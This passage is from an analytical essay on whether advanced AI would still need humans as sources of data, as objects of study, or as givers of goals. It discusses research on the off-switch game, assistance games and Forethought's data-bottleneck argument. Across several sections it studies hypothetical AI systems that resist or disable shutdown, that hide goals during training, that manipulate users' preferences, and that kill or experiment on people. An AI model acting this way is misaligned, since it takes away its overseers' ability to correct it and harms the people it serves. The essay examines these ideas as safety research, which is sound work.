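Under this proposal, people would still choose the goals. For example, a user might ask for help getting fitter. A second network would then combine heart rate, sleep and step counts into a reward, and adjust how it weighs them if the user was dissatisfied. Silver and Sutton expect a small amount of human data to direct a large amount of learning this way.

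Their paper argues a position, and its measured successes come mostly from games, simulators and formal mathematics. They acknowledge that earlier systems of this kind never moved from simulation to open-ended problems in the real world. Slow feedback is one obstacle. A health assistant that has to wait a month to see whether its advice worked gets twelve results a year from each user, while AlphaGo Zero got nineteen a second. A million users would help, but the assistant would still need years to find out whether its advice prevents heart disease.

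Human records contain some information about the world that the people who recorded it never understood. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, on the companion website to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of Tycho Brahe, who recorded the positions of the planets but never worked out the laws behind them. Learning those laws would help a model predict his entries accurately, but models may not learn them in practice. The same page mentions studies in which language models trained on orbits failed to apply Newton's mechanics.

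### Forethought's case for a slowdown

These methods might let AI keep improving after it has learned what it can from people, but perhaps too slowly to matter. The research organisation Forethought examines this possibility in *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (8 September 2026). The paper is about a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI takes over AI research and each software improvement speeds up the next, even though the supply of chips grows slowly.

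The author distinguishes three kinds of data shortage. Developers may lack more data of a kind they already have (quantity), better demonstrations of the same skills (quality), or any data on a skill (coverage). For example, a company might have thousands of finished financial models in Excel but no record of an analyst building one step by step.

The author thinks shortages of training material could significantly delay the point at which AI matches human researchers. Data on coding is abundant, but data on research taste is much scarcer, and what models learn through reinforcement learning doesn't yet carry over well to other tasks. If that continues, developers may have to build practice material for most parts of AI research.

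Once AI has reached that point, the author doesn't expect quantity to be a problem. Software progress means getting the same ability from less computing and data, and researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment.

Quality is more of a problem because of what Forethought calls the human-quality ceiling, roughly the best training material developers can get from existing experts and their work. Developers can improve training material up to that ceiling by filtering text, recording experts, or having a model rebuild software that people have already written. Above it, AI has to create better material than any that exists. The author thinks this is possible because a system can produce better work by thinking longer, and because setting and checking a hard problem is easier than solving it. AlphaGo Zero used search to find better moves by thinking longer, though it had exact rules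 to work from.

The shortage of coverage comes from what Forethought calls the "paradigm tax". Today's models learned about the Transformer, the network design behind most language models, from millions of posts, tutorials and programs, and would have learned much less from the original paper alone. When AI invents a replacement, nobody will have written such material about it. AI could therefore match people on existing techniques but fall behind them on its own inventions. It could write a varied collection of examples for its successors, but that would take time and computing, and models often learn less from machine-written text than from human text.

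Forethought expects both problems to slow progress but not to stop it from accelerating, because they make every step harder by about the same amount. If three successive advances would otherwise take 12, 8 and just over 5 months, making each one 50 percent longer would stretch them to 18, 12 and 8 months. Progress would be slower, but each advance would still take two-thirds as long as the one before. Forethought would be surprised if the two problems together more than doubled the length of the explosion.

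This conclusion depends on the extra difficulty staying constant. If it grew by half with every step, each of the three advances would take 18 months and the acceleration would disappear. Forethought expects it to stay constant because every new technique arrives with no human writing about it, and a system that has learned to cope with this once can do so again. That is plausible for the paradigm tax but less clear for quality, since work could become harder to check as it becomes more advanced, particularly where no automatic check exists.

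Forethought also sets aside a related problem that could "very plausibly" stop the acceleration. Some software improvements may only work well in models trained with more computing and data. Forethought reasonably counts this as a shortage of computing, but if the problem is real, AI progress could stall even without a shortage of data.

### Whether AI can learn to need less data

Forethought's argument about work outside AI research rests on sample efficiency, or how little data a learner needs to master something new. Today's training methods need far more data than people do, and collecting millions of examples of every job could take decades. Forethought expects AI to invent a method at least as efficient as human learning. A thousand people in each job could then wear cameras and record their screens for four months, which would give the AI about 300 years of experience in that job.

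The author sees four ways to achieve this: better training from scratch, better learning from material a model reads while it works, practice data built from a few real examples, and an entirely new approach. The author is unsure about the first, because it isn't clear how much more sample-efficient language-model training has become. The second probably requires models that can remember and reason in an internal form other than words.

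People learn jobs from a few years of ordinary experience, which is the best evidence that a method that learns from few examples is possible. This sample efficiency is also easy to measure. Researchers can give a new method a thousand examples of an unfamiliar task, test it, and compare its score with the old method's. AI could therefore search for better methods, since it already does well on problems where results can be checked automatically.

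A learning method that works on digital tasks would also need to work on physical ones. Forethought argues that learning methods transfer much better than trained networks do. A network that has learned chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's method can learn either game, and the Transformer, developed for text, also handles images and sound. These examples support the claim about transfer, but they don't show that the methods can learn from little data. A person who played ten games of Go a day for forty years would finish about 146,000, while AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million in three days. AlphaGo Zero could learn inefficiently because it played so quickly, but a method for surgery or plumbing would have to learn from far fewer attempts, since each is slow and expensive.

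Human learning is Forethought's only example of a method that needs little data and works almost everywhere. The author points out that evolution produced it without selecting for skill in physics or accounting, whereas AI companies could aim for transfer across tasks and test for it directly. This is a good reason to think they could succeed, but it doesn't show they would succeed as quickly as Forethought's forecast requires. The author guesses that AI would learn most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion, even though companies may refuse to share the data that gives them an advantage.

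### Work without an automatic check

AI companies currently pay for human expertise. Forethought cites reports that OpenAI's Project Mercury paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations. Scale AI, which supplies training data, has moved from crowds of ordinary workers to credentialed experts. The startup Mechanize turns real software into practice environments where models attempt tasks and receive scores.

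These purchases show that experts are still useful to companies that have already collected trillions of tokens of text, but not that AI will always need experts. An hour of human work yields much more training when spent on practice environments than on demonstrations. In the Stanford experiment, 3,323 problems supported more than six million attempts. But an environment for accounting does little to teach nursing, so companies have to buy expertise separately in every field where skills don't transfer.

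Many of those fields also lack a reliable way to check answers. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and concluded that training a model on its own output works where a program can verify answers, as in code and mathematics, and works less well where no program can. The reported gains were largest with formal proof checkers and smallest when models graded their own work. One person classified the papers, and the survey may miss leading companies' best methods because much of their work is unpublished.

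Chen and colleagues describe a literary translation test of nine language models in which revision made translations more fluent but was much less reliable at making them more faithful to the original. A model can easily recognise a smooth sentence but may fail to detect that it has changed the author's meaning.

A model might learn to reason in mathematics and then apply that skill to law or history. There is less evidence on this than the successes in mathematics might suggest, because researchers have mostly trained and tested reasoning models on problems with checkable answers, as *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) points out. Other researchers are trying to train models without a checker. *G-Zero* (2026) applies self-play to open-ended tasks such as writing, but warns that careful filtering remains essential because unrestricted training on a model's own output risks collapse.

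Physical work has fewer written records to learn from, and cameras would fill only part of the gap. They don't record how hard a mechanic pulls on a wrench or why she stopped. They may also miss rare events. If a dangerous fault occurs on average once in a thousand years of work, there is a 74 percent chance that 300 years of recordings contain no example of it, although an experienced worker may have heard about it from a colleague. Forethought accepts that skills specific to one position would take longer to learn, since the AI would have to follow the one person who has them, as an apprentice does.

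## Whether a knowledge-seeking AI would keep humans to learn from them

An AI that no longer needed people to write its training data might still want to study them. Tom Dekan argues in a forum essay, *AI Needs Us?*, that this interest would keep humanity alive even alongside a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. He assumes that such an AI would want to learn as much as possible, and argues that no description or simulation can fully replace people, so an AI that destroyed humanity would lose knowledge it couldn't get any other way.

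### Why an AI might want knowledge

Dekan thinks a superintelligence will already have achieved most of its intermediate goals, which would leave learning as its main motive. He also thinks a system has to value learning about more and more complex things to become superintelligent, and that knowledge brings power.

None of this shows that the AI would value knowledge for its own sake. An intermediate goal is a step toward something else, and the AI would move on once it had achieved it. AlphaGo Zero became better at Go than any person because its training rewarded winning, not curiosity. An AI that wanted knowledge only for power would have no use for facts that couldn't change its decisions. If it were planning a power station on Mercury, it would gain nothing from learning how Portuguese slang will develop.

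Dekan's argument therefore applies mainly to an AI that someone has deliberately made curious. Elon Musk proposed building such an AI when he presented his company xAI in July 2023. Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying that to a superintelligence "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity", and that all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system are probably less interesting. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he added that an AI that eliminated humanity would gain material for only a very small number of extra robots, all much the same, and would "lose the information associated with humanity". He called this a matter of probabilities, not certainties.

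The company still describes its mission in these terms but doesn't rely on curiosity for safety. Its June safety framework (xAI, 2026) gives the mission as understanding the universe through "maximally truth-seeking and helpful AI". To prevent people from losing control of a model, the framework relies on human oversight, training against deception and flattery, and tests in closed environments. *Understand the Universe*, published under the company's other name, SpaceXAI, says the company builds AI to advance "human comprehension". An AI with that goal would need humans, but only because the goal mentions them.

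### Incompressible and irreducible

Dekan uses two ideas from computer science to argue that nothing can replace people as a source of knowledge. The first is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given piece of data. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have very low complexity, because a one-line program can print them. A million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the full list of results can print them. Dekan suggests that the shortest full description of a human life, including every moment and thought, may be as long as the life itself.

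That would make the description of a person long, but not impossible to record. A million coin flips fit into 125 kilobytes, and an AI that had copied them exactly could throw away the coin and lose only its future flips.

Dekan's second idea, computational irreducibility, is about the future. A process is irreducible if no calculation can reach its outcome without going through every step. A clock is reducible, since anyone can work out where its hands will be in a thousand hours without going through each hour. Dekan thinks human society, like the weather, is irreducible. He cites Stephen Wolfram, who coined the term, for the view that a predictor can't be more sophisticated than the system it predicts.

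But irreducibility rules out only shortcuts, so an AI could still simulate a society step by step, and on fast enough hardware the simulation would run faster than the real society. Dekan's better reason for doubting simulations is chaos, the tendency of tiny differences to grow. He cites the physicist Michael Berry's calculation that predicting the ninth collision between billiard balls requires accounting for the gravity of a person standing next to the table, and predicting the 56th requires accounting for every particle in the universe.

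If human societies, like the weather, are sensitive to small differences in starting conditions, no simulation could predict what humanity will be doing in 2300. An AI could still use simulations to learn what societies like ours tend to do, just as a climate model can predict typical January weather decades ahead but not the weather on a particular day. The AI would need real humans only if it cared about their actual history, not just how beings like them behave.

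Dekan also warns that a simulation this detailed might contain conscious beings, in which case switching it off would kill them. That risk would deter only an AI that already objected to killing, and such an AI would have a better reason than curiosity to spare people.

### Pi, noise and better subjects

One reader of Dekan's essay replied that the digits of pi never run out either, so a maximally curious AI would have to build ever larger computers to calculate them, and could use the atoms in people to do it. The reader concluded that Dekan's argument "proves too much", because it doesn't rank the endless things an AI could learn.

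Dekan answered that the AI would prefer more complex subjects, and that humanity is more complex than pi. Humanity is more complex than pi by Kolmogorov's measure, since a short program can produce any number of digits of pi, but random noise is more complex than people by the same measure. *Everything That Doesn't Compress* explains that by Claude Shannon's measure of information, too, pure noise is the most informative message possible, and English is far less informative because so much of it is predictable. Scott Alexander, in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), warns that an AI whose curiosity followed a measure like this might behave well in training and later want to replace humans with noise.

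An AI could care about patterns instead, which seems closer to what Musk and Dekan have in mind. But a description shorter than the full record of human behaviour can capture its patterns, and once an AI had learned and stored them, it would no longer need the people. Dekan's argument works best for an AI that values a source of endless new patterns. Human culture may well be such a source, but it would not be the only one.

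Another of Dekan's readers argued that the most interesting things are those made to be interesting. Nobody designed humanity that way, so a superintelligence could probably make something more interesting. Patel raised a similar objection with Musk, who replied that extra robots would be identical. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, asks in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* why the AI wouldn't make them different. Musk's comparison of people with bare rock is too weak a test, because the AI would be choosing between people and the most interesting thing it could build with the same resources.

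Wanting to understand the universe is also different from wanting it to be interesting. Musk told Patel that a curious AI would want to know where humanity will go. Mowshowitz points out that this question is easiest to answer if humanity has no future. In Alexander's more extreme version, an AI that wants to know the position of every atom in the solar system empties the solar system so that there are no atoms left to locate.

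### Ten thousand people or eight billion

Even an AI that found people fascinating might not need many of them. Suppose it wants to know the average height of human adults, and heights vary with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. If it measures n people at random, the typical error of its estimate, called the standard error, is

10 cm / √n.

The standard error of the average height is 1 millimetre with 10,000 people and about a thousandth of a millimetre with 8 billion. (The AI would then know the exact average for everyone alive, so the remaining error concerns humans in general, including those not yet born.) Measuring 800,000 times as many people makes the estimate only about 900 times as precise. Few questions about height require more precision than a millimetre, so the first 10,000 people provide nearly everything worth knowing about it.

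The same formula applies to any average, such as how often people lie or how quickly they learn a language. Alexander suggests an AI might dissect a few thousand people to learn the basic principles and then run simulations. One of Dekan's readers agreed that an AI would need some real humans to calibrate its simulations, but thought it would have no use for them afterwards.

Dekan accepts that statistical summaries work for some purposes but argues that complex systems often depend on rare events and outliers. Averages hide these, and samples can miss them. If one person in a million has some unusual ability, a random sample of 10,000 people has only a 1 percent chance of including one, while 8 billion people include about 8,000. But rare traits give an AI a reason to examine everyone once, not to keep everyone indefinitely, because it could then keep only the unusual people.

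Dekan's answer is stronger for events that only a large population produces over time. Suppose a kind of invention or religious movement appears on average once per billion person-years. Today's population would produce about eight a year, but a reserve of 10,000 people would take 100,000 years to produce one, and might never do so if it also required cities or universities. An AI that wanted to see such events would have a reason to keep billions of people.

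Dekan's own example is less convincing. He imagines an AI that models the global economy well until a small human innovation or cultural shift makes its predictions wrong. That would be a problem for an AI that had to live with people and predict their behavior. If it had removed them, there would be no human economy to predict, so such surprises could just as easily be a reason to get rid of people.

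An AI that kept a large human population might also not leave it free. Eight billion people who trade and talk with each other provide very few independent observations about whole societies. An AI could learn more by dividing them into 8,000 isolated societies of a million people each and giving each society different conditions. One of Dekan's readers imagined something similar, with thousands of planets where real people live under artificial skies.

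### A source that nothing can replace

Extinction is permanent, which gives an uncertain AI another reason to keep humans. It can't know today everything it will want to ask in a thousand years. Economists use the term option value for the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known, and it can justify preserving something that seems to have little use now.

Suppose the AI could gain 10 units of knowledge by using humanity's land and energy for something else, such as telescopes. Suppose there is also a 1 percent chance that it will one day have questions worth 5,000 units that only humans can answer. Keeping humans would then yield 50 units on average, 40 more than using their resources elsewhere, so the AI should keep them even though it will almost certainly never need them.

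But the AI could instead keep a small reserve of people. If 10,000 people could answer 90 percent of those questions, keeping only them would be worth 45 units and use almost no resources, so the AI would do better than by keeping everyone. Frozen embryos and a good archive might need even fewer resources. Option value is therefore a much stronger reason to preserve the species than to keep most of the people now alive.

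The result changes if keeping everyone takes 1 unit instead of 10, because it would then be worth 49 units, more than the reserve. Musk's remark about the small number of extra robots matters most here. The Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so an AI with industry throughout the solar system would give up very little by leaving the planet alone. An AI still confined to the Earth would compete with people for land, metals and electricity, and it might decide at that stage whether to keep humanity.

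### Fruit flies and chimpanzees

An AI that kept people to study them might still treat them terribly. Alexander observes that many scientists are curious about fruit flies and that "this rarely ends well for the fruit flies". Scientists have built colonies of contented rats to see what would happen, then went back to experiments such as timing how long rats struggle before they drown. An AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer for comparison. It might also lose interest in flourishing people after a thousand years and want to try something else.

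A curious AI would have some reason to leave people alone, because interfering with them would change how they behave. Biologists who study how animals live in the wild try not to disturb them for the same reason. But the AI would need to leave only some groups undisturbed, and it could experiment on everyone else.

Patel objected that people try to understand the universe without helping chimpanzees to spread. Musk replied that people have set up protected areas for chimpanzees and chosen not to exterminate them. But chimpanzees are still endangered, and people protect them partly out of concern for the animals, which curiosity alone would not produce. Musk doesn't claim that his plan would keep people in charge, and he told Patel that humans won't control something vastly more intelligent than they are. The Hungarian newspaper Népszava noted in July 2026 that he had not withdrawn his earlier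 estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will wipe out humanity.

Alexander also doubts that developers could produce the right kind of curiosity. If they rewarded an AI for every action that seemed curious, it might uncover Mayan cities in Guatemala and send probes to the moons of Neptune. But many different goals, including knowing every atom's position, would produce that behaviour in training, and developers might not see which goal the AI had until it was powerful enough to act on it.

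Curiosity would protect a large, free human population only if an AI wanted knowledge for its own sake and cared about the actual future of these particular people. The AI would also have to learn much more from billions of people than from a small reserve and an archive, or need so few resources to keep them all that the difference didn't matter. It would have to prefer watching people live as they choose to experimenting on them, and never find a better use for their resources. The most plausible of these conditions is that the AI would give up little by leaving the Earth alone, at least if it had spread beyond it. The others require a very specific interest in human beings, and developers who knew how to give an AI that interest could probably make it care about people's welfare directly.

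## Whether AI systems need people to give them goals

An AI that didn't need people as writers, teachers or objects of study might still need them to tell it what to do. Some people who hold this view think a machine can't have purposes of its own. Others accept that it can, but expect the machines we build to get their purposes from us. A third group expects machines to need human direction indefinitely. Only a need for continuing direction would make AI dependent on people who are alive at the time. A machine that received its goal long ago might lose nothing if the people who gave it disappeared.

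### Lovelace's objection

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. She wrote that it could not originate anything, but could do whatever people knew how to order it to do.

Turing (1950) replied in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* that machines often surprised him, because he rarely worked out everything his instructions implied. He thought philosophers and mathematicians were especially prone to assume that anyone who knows a fact also knows all its consequences. He had written a short program for the Manchester computer that took one sixteen-figure number and returned another, and he defied anyone to predict new answers from earlier ones. AlphaGo Zero's designers likewise couldn't have told it to play its best moves, because they didn't know them.

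But a machine can surprise people without having purposes, as a roulette wheel does. Turing came closer to the question of purpose when he proposed building a simple "child machine" and educating it with rewards, punishments and orders. Its behavior would depend on its experience as well as its program, but its teacher would still decide what to reward. His reply therefore counters the claim that machines can't do anything new, but not the claim that their goals come from people.

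Turing also compared an idea entering a mind to a neutron entering an atomic pile. In a small pile the disturbance dies away, while in a large enough one it keeps growing. He asked whether a machine could be "supercritical" in this sense. If so, a person might have to supply only the first idea.

### What living things have at stake

Some philosophers and biologists think that only a living thing can have a purpose of its own. Hans Jonas argued in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966) that an organism must keep taking in matter and rebuilding itself or die, so food matters to a bacterium. A homing torpedo steers towards a ship but gains nothing by reaching it. On Jonas's view, the purpose the torpedo serves belongs to the people who launched it.

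Froese and Ziemke's *Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2009) turned this idea into requirements for designers. A system with purposes of its own would have to produce and maintain itself, as a cell does when its chemistry makes the membrane that holds the chemistry together. It would also have to adjust its behaviour to stay within the conditions it can survive. A robot that returns to its charger when its battery falls to 20 percent doesn't qualify, because its designer chose that number, and if the battery runs out, the robot sits undamaged until someone charges it.

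Johannes Jaeger applied a similar argument to current AI in *Artificial Intelligence Is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2024). He argues that living things can set their own goals because they make themselves, whereas an algorithm works towards a target that somebody else has defined. He concludes that today's artificial "agents" are not real agents, and that more development along the same lines won't change that.

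This may well explain why nothing seems to be good or bad *for* a chess program. It doesn't rule out purposes in every possible machine. Froese and Ziemke describe conditions that an artificial system might one day meet, and an automated industry that rebuilt its own parts would come closer than a chatbot does. We also can't infer much from it about how a system without purposes of its own will behave. A heat-seeking missile, for example, will chase a plane without wanting to hit it.

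A machine can even act as if its own survival mattered to it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) repeats co-author Stuart Russell's remark that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. A robot sent for coffee fails if someone switches it off on the way, so a robot that plans well enough may take steps to prevent that, even if its only goal is to fetch the coffee.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, which he called the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. On this view, a system could be brilliant and aim only to increase the number of paperclips. Bostrom allowed for exceptions, such as a system that wants to be stupid and so wouldn't stay intelligent for long. The thesis doesn't address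 which of the possible combinations developers are likely to produce.

If Bostrom is right, an AI can pursue a goal competently without having a life to maintain. He also gives no reason to hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine would notice that its goal is pointless and turn to people for a better one, since being skilled at achieving a goal doesn't include being dissatisfied with it.

### Goals that people supply once

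The goals of today's AI systems clearly come from people, who wrote the training text, chose the rewards and typed the instructions. But that doesn't mean people must keep supplying them. Trustees can carry out a founder's wishes for a century after the founder's death. Natural selection gave people their appetites for sugar and sex, and people act on those appetites without further input from it. They have also invented sweeteners and contraceptives, which satisfy those appetites without doing what the appetites evolved to do.

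The comparison with evolution also shows why a goal's human origin does little to guarantee that people want it. If a system learned a goal that merely produced the right behaviour in training, as Alexander fears a curious AI might, people would have caused the system to have that goal without any of them wanting it.

A capable system can also work out smaller goals from a large one. A person who asks for a program that runs twice as fast doesn't have to say which function to rewrite first. The more steps a machine can plan for itself, the less often it needs instructions. So if AI depends on people for direction in the long run, it must be because people can still tell it things it can't find out or work out alone.

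### What it is worth to ask

The economics writer Noah Smith thinks AI systems will need people to give them goals. He argued in May 2026 that people will always have a comparative advantage in knowing what they want, meaning that they will do best at this relative to machines. He expects people to spend less of their time producing work and more of it checking whether AI has produced what they had in mind. He grants that an AI might some day predict people's wants better than they can themselves, but thinks such an AI would probably have developed goals of its own, so people would still have to keep it on task.

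That last step replaces an AI's need for people with people's need to correct the AI. If an AI has drifted from its task, the people who wanted the task done need to correct it, but the AI can pursue whatever it is now pursuing just as well without their correction. Smith's claim supports the idea that AI depends on people only for an AI that is trying to do what people want and doesn't yet know what that is.

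An assistance game is a formal model of an AI that must learn from people what they want. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) lists its three principles: the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it is uncertain at first what those preferences are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, presents the early version as a game between a person and a robot. Both score according to the person's values, which only she knows. In one example, she makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose she values a staple at 0.51 points and a paperclip at 0.49. If she thinks only of her own two items, she makes two staples. A robot that took this as her ordinary choice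 would infer a clear preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9 points. If she makes one of each, she gives up 0.02 points, but the robot learns that she hardly prefers one to the other and makes 50 of each, worth 50 points.

So one small human choice can direct a great deal of work by a machine. The game also shows how the need for such choices could end. Because the person's values never change, the robot needs no more guidance once it has learned them.

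The off-switch game measures how fast the need fades. A robot is considering an action that is worth U to a person, but it doesn't know U. It can act at once, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or propose the action and wait. A person who knows U and decides rationally will let the robot go ahead if U is positive and switch it off if U is negative. Waiting is therefore worth the average of U with every negative value replaced by zero, or E[max(U, 0)]. The best the robot can do without asking is worth max(E[U], 0). The gain from asking is the difference:

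E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

Suppose a gardening robot estimates an 80 percent chance that its owner would gain 10 points from losing her hedge, and a 20 percent chance that she would lose 20. Cutting the hedge down without asking is worth 4 points on average. Asking is worth 8, because she stops the robot in the bad case, so the gain from asking is 4 points. If the robot later learns enough about her to lower its estimate of the bad case to 1 percent, acting at once is worth 9.7 points and asking is worth 9.9, so the gain from asking falls to 0.2.

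The table gives the gain when the robot's estimate of U follows a bell curve with a mean of 1.

| Standard deviation of the estimate | Chance that the action does harm | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 0.40 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.0042 |
| 0.25 | 0.003% | 0.000002 |

The gain from asking falls much faster than the uncertainty. The gain never reaches zero, but in real life a question also takes up someone's time. If each interruption reduces the payoff by 0.01, the robot should ask when the standard deviation is 1 and act without asking when it is 0.5.

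People could still have a say despite these figures, because the gain from asking them grows with the stakes. When the standard deviation is half the expected benefit, asking is worth about 0.4 percent of that benefit, which is 4 cents on a $10 grocery order and over $4 million on an investment expected to return a billion dollars. A machine that knew people fairly well would therefore keep asking about power stations long after it had stopped asking about groceries.

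People also make mistakes, which lowers the value of their answers. If the hedge owner gives the wrong answer 5 percent of the time, the robot still does much better by asking her at the start. But once it is 99 percent sure, asking is worth 9.4 points, less than the 9.7 from going ahead. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't let the child switch it off.

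Whether an AI should defer to a person also depends on what each of them knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds that a rational AI always defers to a person who is better informed than it is and never to one who is less informed. In most real cases, each knows something the other doesn't. A patient knows which side effects she could live with, while an AI may know better how likely they are. An AI designed to help her would ask which side effects she could accept and work out the prescription itself.

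A developer can't preserve a machine's need for human direction simply by making it less sure of itself. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot produced the most value when it was exactly as uncertain as its evidence warranted. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to accept correction but less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. Companies that compete on how much their systems can do would be under pressure to remove the extra uncertainty.

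### An AI that has finished asking

In the off-switch game, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation. If the robot could learn what she wants some other way, it might do better to disable the switch, get that information, and then decide.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, has developed this into an objection known as fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it with an AI that thinks people want one of three things: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When it starts making blue paperclips, a programmer reaches for the off switch, which is strong evidence against blue. If the AI guesses between the other two, it has a 50 percent chance of being right. Letting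 people switch it off seems better than guessing, as long as they would go on to achieve more than half of what it is aiming for. But it could do better still by refusing to shut down, finding out which of the two remaining products people want, and making that.

If the AI can foresee that it will learn what it needs, it has grounds to resist being shut down even before it knows the answer. If people never wanted a world full of office supplies, all three of its theories are wrong, no matter how many questions it asks.

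Russell, who founded Berkeley's research centre on assistance games, answered that an AI would become certain of such a bad goal only if its designers had ruled out every better one in advance. An AI that began with weak assumptions would act cautiously and ask permission while it had doubts. If it ended up slightly wrong and people got 99.9 percent of what they could have had, they would probably still do far better than on their own. Yudkowsky replied that an AI stops asking when more evidence isn't worth collecting, which can happen well before it is certain. He also expects any learning rule people currently know how to state to end up far from what they value.

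Russell and Yudkowsky disagree about where the learning ends, but both describe an AI that learns from people until learning more is no longer worthwhile. It would then not need people to direct it. People could stop directing it without losing much if Russell is right, but on Yudkowsky's view they would badly want to direct it and might be unable to.

Both arguments concern an idealised machine that explicitly tracks its uncertainty about human values. Developers don't build language models this way, and the 2022 essay points out that current training methods have no obvious place for such tracking. Russell thinks future systems might combine deep learning with parts that people can program more directly. Until such systems exist, the idealised model is more useful for showing how a helpful machine's need for direction would change as it learned than for predicting how existing systems will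 behave.

### Wants that change, and wants that choosing creates

The hedge owner's wishes stay the same while the robot learns about them, but *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that real people's preferences shift with hunger, age and the conditions in which their generation grows up. People can also reverse a choice between two medical treatments when a doctor describes the same odds in terms of deaths instead of survivors. Their apparent preferences can depend on whether a researcher asks them to choose between things, rate them or price them.

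An AI that served such people would need new information about them indefinitely, though perhaps not often. Suppose it knows exactly what a person wants today, but the variance of its estimate rises by 0.25 a year as her tastes drift. After one year the standard deviation is 0.5, and by the table above, asking her is worth about 0.004. After four years the standard deviation is 1 and asking is worth 0.083, and after sixteen years it is 2 and asking is worth 0.40.

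However, the AI might get that information without asking her for instructions. It could watch what she does, or predict how her tastes will change from how other people's tastes changed at her age. People would then supply evidence by living their lives, much as they now supply training text by writing for other purposes.

An AI could also change what its users want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) finds that common training methods can reward a system for influencing users' preferences or for keeping them from changing. For example, a music service might please a listener with broad tastes 60 percent of the time and one with narrow tastes 90 percent of the time. If its designers reward it for pleasing listeners, it can raise its score by narrowing their tastes. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes a related incentive for an AI to persuade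 its user to give it easier instructions. Such systems would need less direction because they had made people easier to satisfy.

A better argument for a lasting human role is that some preferences don't exist until someone chooses. Kanwal and Tran cite research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their preferences had been weak or uncertain. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* adds that people may have no preference yet between two careers or two ways of organising society, and that an AI could push them towards whichever one its designers had programmed it to treat as best.

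A woman deciding whether to become a nurse or a carpenter might be glad of either choice ten years later. If she doesn't have a preference yet, an AI can't learn it by asking her or modelling her brain. It could choose for her, and she might be happy with the result, but she would not have made this decision about her own life.

This argument holds however much the machine learns because, unlike Smith's claim, it doesn't depend on people knowing more about themselves than the machine does. But it applies only if the machine's goals include letting people make their own decisions. An AI that aimed only to satisfy customers could choose everyone's career and still achieve its goal. Developers may have excellent reasons to build AI that leaves such choices to people, but the AI would then need people because its developers had chosen to design it that way.

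### Whether discovery needs a human audience

People might also be needed to judge what is worth discovering. An AI doing endless research would have to tell promising new ideas from pointless ones, and so far people have supplied that standard. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) gives a definition that helps to test whether people are needed for this. It calls a system open-ended if an observer finds the series of things it produces both novel and learnable.

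Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting the system's T-th product after seeing the first t. The series is novel if, for an observer who stops watching at any point t, some later product is always harder to predict than any given earlier one. That is, for every T after t there is a later T′ with

E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

The series is learnable if seeing more of it always helps, so that for t < t′ < T,

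E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

For example, suppose an engineering student studies a machine's first 10 aircraft designs and tries to predict later ones. Her average error is 5 for the 20th design and 30 for the 100th, so later designs are harder to predict, as novelty requires. If she studies the first 90 designs, her error for the 100th falls to 12, so she is also learning. A television showing random noise fails the test because it offers no more novelty once she has learned that the picture is noise. A television that someone keeps switching to unrelated channels also fails, because nothing she has seen helps her predict what comes next.

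Whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine a mouse that finds every aircraft new but can't understand any of them, and an alien engineer who understands them all and finds nothing new. They describe people as the "pre-eminent" observers but allow any other kind, partly so that the definition covers biological evolution, which produced new forms for billions of years before anyone studied them. Their main condition is that the observer's standard for measuring errors must be fixed before it knows anything about the system, and another AI could meet that condition.

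Hughes and colleagues suggest building a stand-in for the human observer into the system. A language model could fill this role because it has learned from human writing what people tend to find interesting. They also note that an AI with a better memory than ours could keep finding its own work novel and learnable after people could no longer follow it. By their definition, the AI would then no longer be open-ended for us, even though it was still making progress.

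They want people to remain the observers for safety and usefulness. Without guidance, a system exploring all of mathematics might end up producing obscure theorems that nobody wants, as Bailey and colleagues' theorem-writing model did on a small scale.

But AI systems could also get guidance from sources other than people. A wind tunnel test can show that an aircraft design is bad, and a market or a battlefield can show that a working aircraft isn't worth its cost. People are indispensable only for judging whether a discovery is valuable to people, which an AI with other aims doesn't need to know.

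### Who directs AI research now

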